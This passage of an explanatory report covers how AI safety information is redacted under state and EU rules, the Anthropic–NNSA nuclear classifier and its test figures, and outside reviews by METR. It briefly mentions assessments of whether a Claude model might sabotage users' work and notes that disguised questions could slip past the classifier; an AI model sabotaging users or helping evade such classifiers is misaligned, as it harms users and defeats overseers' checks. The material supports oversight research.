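| California, SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as those grounds allow | The developer, which must keep it for five years |
| New York, RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Trade secrets, public safety, privacy, other laws | None stated | State officials on request, except for what federal law protects |
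| EU code of practice | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | None stated | The EU's AI Office, except for what national security law protects |

California's duty to explain redactions is useful because readers learn that something is missing. A developer that withheld the pass mark of a biological test, for example, would have to state that it had removed a scoring detail on grounds such as public safety, and critics could argue that publishing a pass mark endangers nobody. Critics have much less to dispute when they see only a bare notice, such as the entry "[Appendix redacted]" in the contents list of an earlier Anthropic risk report.

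But under SB 53, no one automatically receives the unredacted text. The state's lawyers would first have to suspect a violation and then seek the document. Developers do have to send California's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but the public cannot obtain these through a records request. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A false claim to be below a threshold could therefore be illegal, though the fine would be small for a company with billions in revenue.

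New York's AI act originally gave state officials more information than it does now. The legislature's June 2025 version let the attorney general read a developer's safety protocol with almost nothing removed, and it required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Amendments in 2026 brought the act largely into line with California's.

Under the European code, companies give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each covered model. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce serious risks. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials who receive this material to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. The code reverses the usual arrangement for confidential guidance, since the company sets the exact limit and tells the regulator privately. The regulator can challenge a limit it thinks is too high,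 but independent scientists, who might have noticed the problem first, see only the summary.

### A classifier for nuclear questions

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had a different problem, because each side had information it could not or would not share. The agency's scientists know which questions would help someone build a nuclear weapon, but much of that knowledge is Restricted Data. Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations.

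Starting in 2024, the agency's experts tested what Claude would reveal about nuclear weapons. They then wrote a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones, such as those about power stations or medical isotopes. They kept the list at a level of secrecy low enough to share with Anthropic's engineers. The engineers used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups, and tested the classifier on several hundred invented prompts.

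In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8 percent of the harmful test prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96 percent. Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, roughly three-quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful, a far larger share than in real conversations with Claude, where almost nobody is trying to build a bomb.

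The absence of false alarms is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the test had 100 harmless prompts and the classifier really does flag 3 percent of such conversations by mistake. Its chance of getting through the test without a false alarm would be:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A test of that size could not quite rule out an error rate of 3 percent, which would produce 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics. Anthropic found some false alarms in real use, when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and it added an extra review step to deal with them. The rate of missed prompts is also uncertain, because a determined user would disguise his questions more carefully than the writers of a first test did.

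Anthropic published its method and the test figures, and offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The company and the agency kept the list of warning signs confidential, like the guidance for American power plants. Like those plants, Anthropic has nothing to gain from getting close to the limit. The classifier also restricts what users can get out of a model and doesn't limit which models anyone may build.

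### Classified tests and a voluntary accord

In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI with a classified annex. Under the public part, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute would run voluntary, unclassified tests of new models, the National Security Agency would develop classified tests for cyberattacks, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological risks. The public part described the annex only as covering further sensitive matters, such as how to counter adversaries' use of AI, so nobody without clearance can tell whether the annex contains an operative threshold. The US government did publish a companion document listing the uses of AI forbidden to its own national security agencies.

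In November 2024 the institute set up a task force with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others, to test models for dangers to national security. No public record seems to give a score at which any of these agencies would try to stop a model.

Classified testing can measure how much more capable a model becomes when someone combines it with restricted material, such as secret weapons research or undisclosed software flaws. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this "asset gain". A company without the material cannot measure it. The gain could be large. They cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by a thousand would. But only the few organisations that hold such secrets could use a model this way, and the researchers warn that results from one secret collection may not carry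 over to another. A limit based on these tests would be hard to explain to a developer who had never seen them.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations, and other press accounts mention internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. None of these is a measurable limit, and the accord is voluntary, so an auditor would have to judge a company mainly against thresholds the company had set for itself.

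### Reviewers who see more than the public

Developers can answer the complaint that outsiders can't check these claims by letting a few of them read everything. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has tried this with Anthropic. In a pilot that METR (2025) describes, Anthropic supported its case with internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) later reviewed the unredacted text of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, so it could tell the public whether the passages redacted from the public version mattered, without revealing them.

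In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. After reading the report and unpublished material, METR's researchers wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the argument but does not find that the risk is high. A member of the public with only the published report could not have known whether the unpublished evidence supplied the missing support.

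Anthropic still controlled the terms of the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part. It did neither, and the three METR researchers state that they changed none of their conclusions. Even so, the public might never learn of a review that a company vetoed.

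Anthropic gave up that veto in October 2026, under a new agreement with METR. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published because they feared trade secrets would leak.

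Anthropic explained that some safety information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training, so it would give reviewers deep access and let them publish their conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that the company compared this to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison slightly overstates the reviewers' independence, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot choose or remove them, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

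Outside reviewers also have unequal access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report, including CB-2, one of the most disputed thresholds. It has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so it has less freedom than METR. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

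METR's six researchers are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture (their internal design). They could probably still check a limit on training compute, because that doesn't depend on the design. But if a ban on particular research methods covered a new kind of architecture, they would have no way to see whether Anthropic was using it.
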